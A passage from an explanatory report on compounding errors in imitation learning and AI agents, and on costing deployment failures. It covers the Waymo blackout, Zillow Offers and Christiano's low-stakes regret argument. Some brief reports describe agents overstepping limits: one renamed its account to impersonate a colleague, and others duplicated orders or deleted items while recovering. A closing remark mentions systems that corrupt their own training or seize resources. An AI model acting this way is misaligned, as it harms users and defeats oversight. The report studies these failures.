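If a good driver can bring the car back into its lane within seconds, u is small and the regret grows in proportion to T. If one wrong turn sends the car off a bridge, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than εT². The method also needs an expert who is willing to label many situations, which can be expensive.

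Later work found that plain copying can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied learners that minimise the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. They analysed whole demonstrations instead of single steps, and found that regret is at most about:

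R log|Π| / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from, and R is the total reward at stake in the task. The formula does not include the task length T. If every step carries its own reward, R and the regret grow only in proportion to T. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the learner's regret once the researchers put rewards on a common scale.

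This result requires that the policies available to the learner include the expert's own, that the expert always act the same way in the same situation, and that the learner use the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, the T² growth returns. The first condition is the hardest to meet in practice, since a human driver may react to sounds or memories that the recordings leave out.

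Foster and colleagues' theory suits choices from a fixed list, such as the next word or the next move in a game, where a learner can match the expert exactly. When the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, the learner can only come close to the expert's choice. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these small mismatches can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push dies away, if the learner's actions are a smooth, deterministic function of the situation.

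The proof uses two possible systems that a learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. Each system has an expert that keeps it stable, but that expert's actions would make the other system unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but a poor imitation of either expert. A learner that imitates well must therefore destabilise one of the systems, and its small errors grow in that system.

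In a simulation built to be hard in this way, ordinary copying accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which draws its actions at random from a learned distribution, did better. Committing to four or eight actions at a time, known as action chunking, helped further. Sending no control signal eventually produced smaller errors than every learned policy, because its errors started large but did not grow. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can also prevent the growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both action chunking and these broader demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself can be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in errors.

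### Errors in a language model's context

A language model's context is the text it receives as input, and in a long task much of it is the model's own earlier answers. In September 2025 Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes in the context cause further mistakes. Their task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and give the new total. A turn counted as correct if the model changed the total by the right amount, even if the old total was wrong.

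The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with constant accuracy would have those odds if it got about 95% of turns right. Qwen3 32B started out more accurate than that, but accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

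A model's accuracy could fall during a long task because the context grows or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the history had no errors, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Length was the same in these comparisons, so the errors must have caused the extra fall, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

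Larger models handled long histories better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but they still did worse as the share of errors in the history rose. One explanation the researchers offer is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

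When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, earlier errors no longer lowered their accuracy, which was the same at turn 100 even if every previous answer was wrong. These models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reasoned afresh each time. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered more.

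Other remedies were less general. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but it suits only tasks that don't need older information. Telling the models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context because the checks were so long, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks.

The researchers also measured how many words a reasoning model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table applies the pⁿ formula to their results.

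| Model (tested in 2025) | Steps in one turn | Accuracy per step, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step separates a horizon of 120 steps from one of more than 2,000. Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, so the scores don't show current limits.

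Adding numbers is also much simpler than real work, so Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs on three agent benchmarks to look for self-conditioning. They estimated that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. These figures depend on judgement, because such tasks often have several reasonable next steps and no clean way to rewrite the history.

### Long conversations

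People often give a chatbot their requirements bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated such conversations with 15 language models on six kinds of task and compared the results with giving each model the full instructions at once. In the conversations, performance was 39% lower on average. The models lost some ability, but most of the drop came from less reliable results. Once a model went wrong, it usually did not recover.

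Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough but misjudge what the user wants. Results in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) give this view some support. One copy of a model saw a request spread over several turns and was trained to match the answers of another copy that saw the whole request at once. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. Since both were copies of the same model, the ability must already have been there. The results don't show how much of the original drop came from misreading the user and how much from the model's own early guesses remaining in the context.

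### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The research organisation METR tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a human needs, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard rate explained the results about as well as METR's own curve. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of human work, given that it hasn't failed already. If this rate is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps.

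If the model is right, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

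In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and λ sets the overall scale. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with most values around 0.6, and a value of about 0.37 for humans. The choice of curve matters a great deal away from the 50% point. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two versions give:

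| Task length | Success if the hazard rate is constant | Success if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% |

The same agent's 99% horizon would be 52 seconds with a constant failure rate and 3 seconds with k = 0.6. METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", although they are the ones that matter for work where failure has serious consequences.

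*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a falling hazard curve can come from differences between tasks, even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Overall success is 55% on one-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate that gave 55% at one hour would give only 9% at four. Although the rate is constant within each task, it seems to fall overall because nearly all the long tasks that succeed are easy ones. Running the same task repeatedly and recording where each run fails would help to separate the effect of task differences from a real gain in reliability.

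The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty across different kinds of work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 agent runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A robot agent may reliably move one coloured cube but fail completely at a three-step task, while web agents can handle three steps well. In longer tasks, more of the failures came from bad plans and forgotten requirements, so a long task can involve difficulties that hardly arise in a short one. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

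### Recovery

The pⁿ formula can be adjusted for recovery. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors in time, only the remaining errors fail the task, and for small error rates the horizon becomes 1/(1 − r) times as long. At 99% accuracy per step, repairing 90% of errors would extend the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1%.

In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from its errors on two benchmarks of tasks that require many uses of software tools. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged each step and found errors in 84% of runs. The agent later recovered from 19% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that had any. On one of the benchmarks, τ²-Bench, it corrected every error in only 3% of such runs. In the adjusted formula, a recovery rate of 19% would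 extend a horizon of 69 steps only to about 85. Larger models may recover more often, and Li and Cai's training method improved recovery.

Agents often fail to correct a mistake even when they have evidence of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Claude to read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error that led to failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run from outside this sample, an agent had to get a file location from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

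An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contained only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents repair an error and go on to succeed. It does show that detecting an error and repairing it are separate abilities. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix it in 35 of the runs. In most of the others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again.

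An agent can also make an error worse by trying to recover from it. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies agents that write and run code in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A block of code might add an item to a shopping cart, save an address and then crash while placing an order. If the agent rewrites the whole block and runs it again, it may repeat the first two actions, which have already taken effect.

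The researchers examined 143 such cases with a clear outcome and found that the agent then did harm in 30. After weighting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimated the rate at 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). In 20 of the 30 cases the agent duplicated an action, in 4 it deleted something, and in 6 it did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. All 30 harms remained at the end of the run. The rate was 15% for models from 2025 and 2026 and 30% for older ones, but one model accounted for most of the newer cases, and nearly all the cases came from the shopping app. Some of the wrong orders may also have been ordinary planning errors that would have happened without a crash.

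A standard defence in software is to give each operation an identifier, so that a repeated request returns the earlier result instead of acting twice. In a small trial with 17 cases, this did not noticeably reduce the harm, because the model gave a repeated operation a new identifier. The pⁿ formula measures only whether the task succeeds. Any total of the harm across a deployment's users should also include duplicate payments and deleted files, even if the agent eventually finishes the job.

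### Splitting and voting

Another approach is to correct each step before the next one begins. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Even at 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of finishing without an error is practically zero.

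The researchers gave every move to a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so there was no long history of mistakes to imitate. The system repeated the call until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the right one wins with probability:

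1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At 99% accuracy per call, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves without error. A lead of four raises this to 99% and takes about four calls per move on average. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical. The splitting is essential because if each call had to produce many moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them, and the number of calls needed would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call. In the actual run, the system used a lead of three and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

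Horizon length therefore depends on the whole system as well as the model inside it. But the puzzle was unusually suitable because the researchers knew the strategy in advance, each position could be described briefly, and every step had a single right answer under that strategy. Much real work has none of these properties. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only a little in their running-sum task. They kept the conversation in the context, so the same earlier mistakes may have influenced all the votes.

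The calculation also assumes that repeated calls make their mistakes independently. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on a sample of 10,000 steps, and it got none of them wrong both times. Over the full million steps, however, when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. The researchers removed some of the shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

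If the model's most common answer to a step is wrong, more voting makes the result worse. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If voting continues until one answer leads by four votes, the right answer wins 16% of the time. If the required lead is eight votes, it wins 4% of the time. Every call uses the same parameters, so the calls share the same gaps in training data and the same shortcut features. Voting is therefore least dependable on unfamiliar inputs, where the model is also most likely to need correcting.

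## How is the total cost of many small failures calculated?

An AI agent that places the same shopping order twice costs one person a small sum. If the agent serves a hundred thousand people a day, its operator has to decide whether such mistakes justify a repair, a human check or withdrawal, and needs a total to decide. The basic calculation multiplies the number of requests by the probability of a failure and the average loss per failure, then adds up the results for each kind of failure:

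cost of failures = N × (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …)

Here N is the number of requests, p₁ is the probability that a request ends in the first kind of failure, and L₁ is the average loss when it does. If 1% of 10,000 requests lead to a mistaken refund of $50, those failures cost $5,000.

### Retries, review and delay

Operators also pay to prevent failures and to put them right. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for comparing deployments of language models, write the expected cost of one request as:

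C = C_infer + C_retry + C_review + Σ pₖLₖ

C_infer is the cost of running the model, C_retry is the cost of further attempts, and C_review is the cost of human checking. The last term in the formula covers every kind of failure k whose loss has a defensible price, such as wasted staff time or a contractual penalty. A model that is cheap per call can be expensive overall if its users often have to try again.

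The framework then subtracts this cost from U, the value of the requests that the system completes correctly:

RADE = U − λC

The factor λ converts cost into units of value, and equals 1 if both are in dollars. A failed request adds nothing to U, and any damage it does adds to C. Lₖ excludes the value of the task itself so that the same loss isn't counted twice. For example, if an assistant books the wrong flight, the request adds nothing to U, and the cancellation fee counts toward Lₖ.

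Abbas and colleagues use an example to explain why they subtract cost from value instead of dividing value by cost. One system completes 20% of requests correctly at $0.01 per request, another completes 90% at $0.10, and each correct completion is worth $1. The first delivers $20 of value per dollar spent, and the second delivers $9. But the first nets $0.19 per request and the second nets $0.80, so any sensible operator would choose the second.

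The framework caps the average response time but doesn't count delay as a loss. That suits a chatbot, where a few extra seconds rarely matter. When a stalled car blocks a street, each extra minute does more damage, so it makes sense to count the delay as a loss too.

### Harms without an agreed price

Some harms have no defensible price, such as a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data. People may agree that one is worse than another without agreeing on a sum of money for either. Abbas and colleagues leave these harms out of the cost and give each one a limit:

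pₖ ≤ εₖ

Here εₖ is the highest probability per request that the operator will tolerate. The framework keeps severity scores separate from dollar costs for two reasons. First, adding a severity score of 4 to a cost of $4 gives a number with no unit. Second, putting a price on a severe failure would allow savings elsewhere to offset it. If a disclosure of medical records counted as $10,000, a large enough saving on computing could make it acceptable. Under the framework, an operator first rejects every system that breaks a limit, then compares the net value of the rest.

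Setting a limit still requires a hard judgement, because somebody has to choose ε. If an operator rejects a tighter limit that would cost $1 million a year and prevent two disclosures, it has implicitly valued preventing each one at less than $500,000. A limit per request also ignores volume. At 100,000 requests a day, a probability of one in a million means a severe harm about every ten days. If traffic grows tenfold, the system still meets its limit but causes about one severe harm a day. Large deployments therefore also need a limit on the expected number of severe harms per year.

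### A worked example

Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day and fails in 1% of them, which makes 1,000 failures. Then 5% of the traffic becomes unfamiliar, perhaps because customers start asking about a new product, and the assistant fails in 10% of those conversations. The overall failure rate becomes:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

A rise of less than half a percentage point in the failure rate adds 450 failures a day, or 27,000 in 60 days. This total is the assistant's regret, measured in failures, relative to a comparison system that itself fails in 1% of all conversations. An employee who reads 200 random conversations a day would expect to find about three failures instead of two, so the rise could realistically go undetected for 60 days.

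| Loss per failure | Extra cost after 7 days | After 60 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3,150 | $27,000 | $164,250 |
| $10 | $31,500 | $270,000 | $1.6 million |
| $100 | $315,000 | $2.7 million | $16.4 million |

Halving either the loss per failure or the time to detection halves the total, if repair immediately follows detection. Early detection matters more if the unfamiliar share is growing. If that share rises steadily from 0% to 10% over the 60 days, there are again 27,000 extra failures, but half of them occur in the last 18 days.

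A single figure for loss per failure also doesn't show which failures account for most of the cost. Suppose 90% of failures cost $1 because the user rephrases the question, 9% cost $20 in staff time, and 1% cost $1,000 because the assistant has sent a payment to the wrong account. The average is $12.70, and the extra failures cost about $343,000 in 60 days. The payment errors account for 79% of that sum. Halving the number of $1 failures would reduce the failure rate by 45% but the cost by less than 4%.

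The same figures can be used to decide which conversations a human should check. Suppose a check costs $2 and catches every failure. Checking a conversation is worthwhile if its probability of failure times the loss exceeds $2. The average loss per failure would have to exceed $200 for familiar traffic and $20 for unfamiliar traffic. It is $12.70, so checking every conversation of either kind would cost more than it saves. But if the $1,000 errors arise only in conversations about payments, and these make up 250 of the 5,000 unfamiliar conversations each day, checking those 250 costs $500 and prevents about $5,000 of losses. Abbas and colleagues recommend this kind of routing, based on the consequences of a mistake as well as its probability.

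### When failures coincide

If each of 1,000 driverless cars has a 1% chance of needing a remote employee's help in any hour, and the causes are independent, about 10 cars will need help in a typical hour. More than 20 will need help in fewer than two hours out of a thousand. A shared cause, such as a power cut, can make all 1,000 need help at once.

For n cars with the same probability p, and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of requests is:

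√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The standard deviation of the total is about 3 if failures are uncorrelated and about 32 if their correlation is 0.1. The average is 10 in both cases, so an operator who plans from the average won't notice the difference. Months of records with few failures won't show it either if the shared cause hasn't yet occurred.

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures, so the cost formula would still be right if the loss per failure were fixed. Often it isn't, because failures that happen together can make each other worse. Suppose 20 employees answer requests from 1,000 cars, and each request takes one minute. In 999 hours out of 1,000, each car has a 0.9% chance of needing help, and in the remaining hour every car asks at the same moment, so the overall probability is still about 1%. The cars stand still for a total of about 9,000 minutes in the ordinary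 hours and 25,500 minutes in the bad hour, when the queue takes 50 minutes to clear. The bad hour therefore accounts for a tenth of the requests but almost three-quarters of the delay.

In this example, total delay grows roughly with the square of the number of simultaneous requests. Blocked streets and unanswered phones can make it grow faster.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

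A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the answer before crossing. Waymo wrote in a blog post on the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that it had adopted these checks as a precaution in its early deployment and that they had worked during smaller outages.

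Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

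SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a street while firefighters were heading to an active fire, and a third was in the way at the burning substation. One bus was delayed by 41 minutes. Most of the reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because cancelling new rides doesn't move cars that have already stopped.

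| Count for 20 December | Number | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals that the cars crossed | more than 7,000 | Waymo |
| Waymo cars in the outage area | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or longer | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Cars that staff or first responders retrieved by hand | at least 63 | SFCTA |
| Separate incidents in city records | 42 (6 a week earlier) | SFMTA |

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, published the retrieval figure after a public hearing in March 2026. Its summary also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's filing gives the number of stops, and the same car can stop more than once.

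The 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic delays and other drivers' erratic behaviour, and Waymo didn't say how many happened at dark signals, so dividing the stops by the crossings doesn't give a failure rate. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so together they add up to at least 53 hours of standing cars. The total could be far higher, but at the hearing Waymo declined to reveal how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote employees it had per car.

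City records have the opposite weakness. SFMTA considers them a serious undercount because staff put emergency work before paperwork. The agency also can't separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city had documented at least four.

These cars had explicit rules for a dark signal, but the number of dark signals at once was new, and a test of one car at one intersection could not have revealed the problem. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, which Smith wrote soon after the outage, suggests that handling a queue poorly can create longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Smith also noticed that some stalled cars were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This is hard to arrange if the software treats every car as independent.

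Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars in such a region no longer need to ask for help at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Other shared causes of failure remain. Stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during the 4 July celebrations (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). In November the company paused its service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

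### Zillow's losses on home buying

A shared error cost the property company Zillow hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. Its Zillow Offers service bought houses from their owners, renovated them and resold them. An algorithm helped set the offers, and profit depended on forecasting what each house would sell for months later. On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

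Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2021, gives the full-year loss before tax for the segment that contained the service:

| Part of the loss | $ million |
|---|---|
| Write-downs on houses bought for more than they would fetch | 408 |
| Restructuring | 71 |
| Interest | 64 |
| All other costs, minus income | 338 |
| Total | 881 |

The write-downs are the closest measure of what the bad prices cost, and they make up 46% of the loss. Much of the rest was the cost of running the business. The segment had also lost $320 million in 2020, or about $60,000 for every house it sold, compared with $57,000 per house in 2021.

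Even the $408 million can't all be attributed to the algorithm's errors. According to the court order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), investors suing Zillow allege that it had fallen behind its competitors and started a programme called Project Ketchup to buy houses faster, in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. The investors also allege that the algorithm had earlier underestimated price growth, which caused Zillow to miss its buying targets, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. If these allegations are true, the algorithm's first error was to bid too low, and managers then overcorrected.

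Zillow sold 15,436 houses in 2021 at an average of $387,600. An extra 7% on each would come to about $419 million, slightly more than all the write-downs. Managers probably didn't add the maximum to every offer, so this is an upper estimate, and their increases could account for anything from a small share of the write-downs to most of them. In an appeal, Zillow Group (2026) argued about when it had first revealed the manual increases, so their existence doesn't seem to be in dispute. No court has yet tested their size or effect, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives September 2027 as the trial date. In its annual report, Zillow also blames the pandemic, shortages of labour and supplies, and limited capacity. Slow renovation would have made prices harder to forecast, because Zillow would have had to predict them further ahead.

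Zillow would have had part of this problem with any pricing model. Its public price estimates had a median error of 7.26% for houses not on the market. If errors of that size were independent, they would almost cancel out over 15,000 purchases. But a wrong forecast for the whole housing market causes errors in the same direction on every purchase, so the loss grows with the number of houses bought. Owners are also more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. A company therefore tends to buy the houses it has overvalued, even if its estimates are right on average.

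### Who bears the cost

Zillow was spending its own money, so its accounts recorded the cost of its overpayments. Some of that cost was a transfer to homeowners, who received more than their houses later proved to be worth. A total for society would exclude the transfer and include harms missing from the write-downs, such as the disruption to employees who lost their jobs.

In the blackout, most of the harm fell on people who had no contract with Waymo. A patient waited for an ambulance, passengers sat on a blocked bus, and the city paid dispatchers to wait on hold. Smith describes first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin as "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives acknowledged that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its cars. If an operator includes only its own expenses in L, these harms count as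 zero, and a policy that shifts work to the public appears to save money.

The assistant in the worked example also imposes costs on its users, though on a smaller scale. If each of its 27,000 extra failures wastes ten minutes, users lose 4,500 hours. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $90,000, none of which appears in the operator's budget unless users complain or leave.

### How uncertain the total is

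Operators usually know the number of requests almost exactly. They are less certain of the probability of failure, because a test gives the rate only for its own mix of requests, and many failures may not appear in the logs. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of harmful request by how common that kind is in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. The failure rate for hate or toxicity was about twice as high, but such requests were also more common in real conversations, so the expected number of failures was about six times as high.

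The loss per failure, L, is usually the least certain factor. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass and failure rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Most published test results therefore help to estimate how often a system fails, p, but are little help in estimating L.

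Because the formula multiplies its factors, their errors multiply too. Suppose the true failure rate and the time to detection could each be half or double the estimate, and the loss per failure could be five times lower or higher. If these errors are independent, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 6.6 in each direction, so the $343,000 in the example becomes a range from $52,000 to $2.3 million. Estimating the failure rate to within 20% would reduce the factor only to 5.8, because most of the uncertainty comes from the loss per failure.

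Small samples also tend to miss the most expensive failures. In the worked example, 1% of failures cost $1,000 each. An auditor who examined 100 random failures would have a 37% chance of finding none of these, and would then estimate the average loss at about $2.70 instead of $12.70. The estimated 60-day cost would be $74,000, less than a quarter of the true figure.

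## Can retraining keep the total cost small?

The assistant in the worked example made 450 extra failures a day for as long as its operator left it unchanged. The usual repair is retraining, in which the operator collects examples of the new questions, adds correct answers, and adjusts the system's parameters to fit them. The total cost then depends on how much performance the system loses while it adapts and how often it has to adapt again.

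Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the total cost stays small if the stakes are low, meaning that a few decisions can't matter much, so we care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than retraining takes. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts before the losses add up to much. Christiano uses this assumption to set aside the problem of unfamiliar inputs and work on the separate problem of choosing what to train a system for. He doesn't claim that it holds for every real deployment.

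### The target

Christiano measures regret, the loss beyond that of a comparison system, against an aligned system, one that makes the decisions people would want and is otherwise as capable as the real one. His target over T decisions is:

regret = O(ρk√T)

ρ is the most that any single decision can change the total outcome, if all later decisions are good. The retraining delay k is how many decisions later the system can use what it learned from a given one, so k = 1 means that each decision can benefit from all earlier ones. O(…) means "at most a constant times …", where the constant doesn't depend on T.

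If we ignore the constant, a system with ρ = $1 and k = 1 would lose about $1,000 over a million decisions, out of a possible $1 million. Regret per decision is about ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as the deployment goes on.

### Where the formula comes from

The argument first assigns every loss to one decision. Let V_t be the expected value of the whole deployment if the real system makes the first t decisions and the comparison system makes the rest. Then V₀ belongs to the comparison system, V_T belongs to the real one, and:

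regret = V₀ − V_T = (V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + … + (V_{T−1} − V_T)

Each bracketed term is the effect of letting the real system make one more decision, including any later consequences, and is at most ρ. The proof of DAgger's guarantee uses the same technique. So far, we have shown only that regret is at most ρT.

Learning reduces the total. Suppose that after each decision, training moves the parameters θ a small step against the gradient g_t, the direction in which the loss on that decision rises fastest. With step size η, the new parameters are θ_t − ηg_t. Let θ* be the comparison system's parameters, D their distance from the starting point, and G the largest possible gradient. Expanding the squared distance to θ* gives:

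|θ_{t+1} − θ*|² = |θ_t − θ*|² − 2η g_t·(θ_t − θ*) + η²|g_t|²

If the loss is convex, the extra loss on decision t is at most g_t·(θ_t − θ*). A costly decision therefore moves the parameters closer to θ*, apart from the small last term. The squared distance starts at D² and can't fall below zero, so adding up all T steps gives:

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The first term is the extra loss from the time taken to reach θ*, which is large if the steps are small. The second is the extra loss from adjusting too much to single examples, which is large if the steps are large. Setting η = D/(G√T) makes the two terms equal and gives a total of DG√T. One decision's loss can differ by at most DG between the starting parameters and θ*, so DG corresponds to ρ.

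With a longer delay, each correction arrives up to k − 1 decisions late. By then the parameters have moved by at most (k − 1)ηG, which adds at most (k − 1)ηG² to the loss on each decision. Over T decisions, this adds at most (k − 1)DG√T, so the limit becomes kDG√T. Using smaller steps to suit the delay would make the limit grow with √k instead of k.

### Neural networks aren't convex

A loss is convex if, between any two settings of the parameters, it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those settings. A neural network's loss is not convex. Swapping two of the network's internal units, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged, but a network halfway between the two versions usually has a higher loss than either. Without convexity, the gradient at one setting doesn't limit how much better θ* could be, so the proof fails.

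Christiano replies that the real model should be compared with the best model that training can find. If training gets stuck, that limits the aligned model as well as the real one. He thinks any satisfactory plan for alignment already needs a reason to expect that an aligned model isn't much harder to find than a misaligned one, and that this is most of what the regret argument needs. He calls the argument heuristic, but says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with it and that he would change his mind if experiments contradicted it.

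That reply is reasonable for his purpose, but it gives an operator less assurance than it seems to, because low regret means only that the system does about as well as the model it is compared with. If the best model that training can find still loses five cents per decision, a million decisions lose $50,000, however quickly the system adapts.

### When are the stakes low?

The limit is useful only if ρk, the damage the system could do before retraining takes effect, is small compared with the total value at stake. A bad film recommendation easily meets this condition, but a fatal crash doesn't because no later correction can reverse it. Christiano's condition also rules out systems that could quickly corrupt their own training process or take control of resources, because retraining would then stop working.

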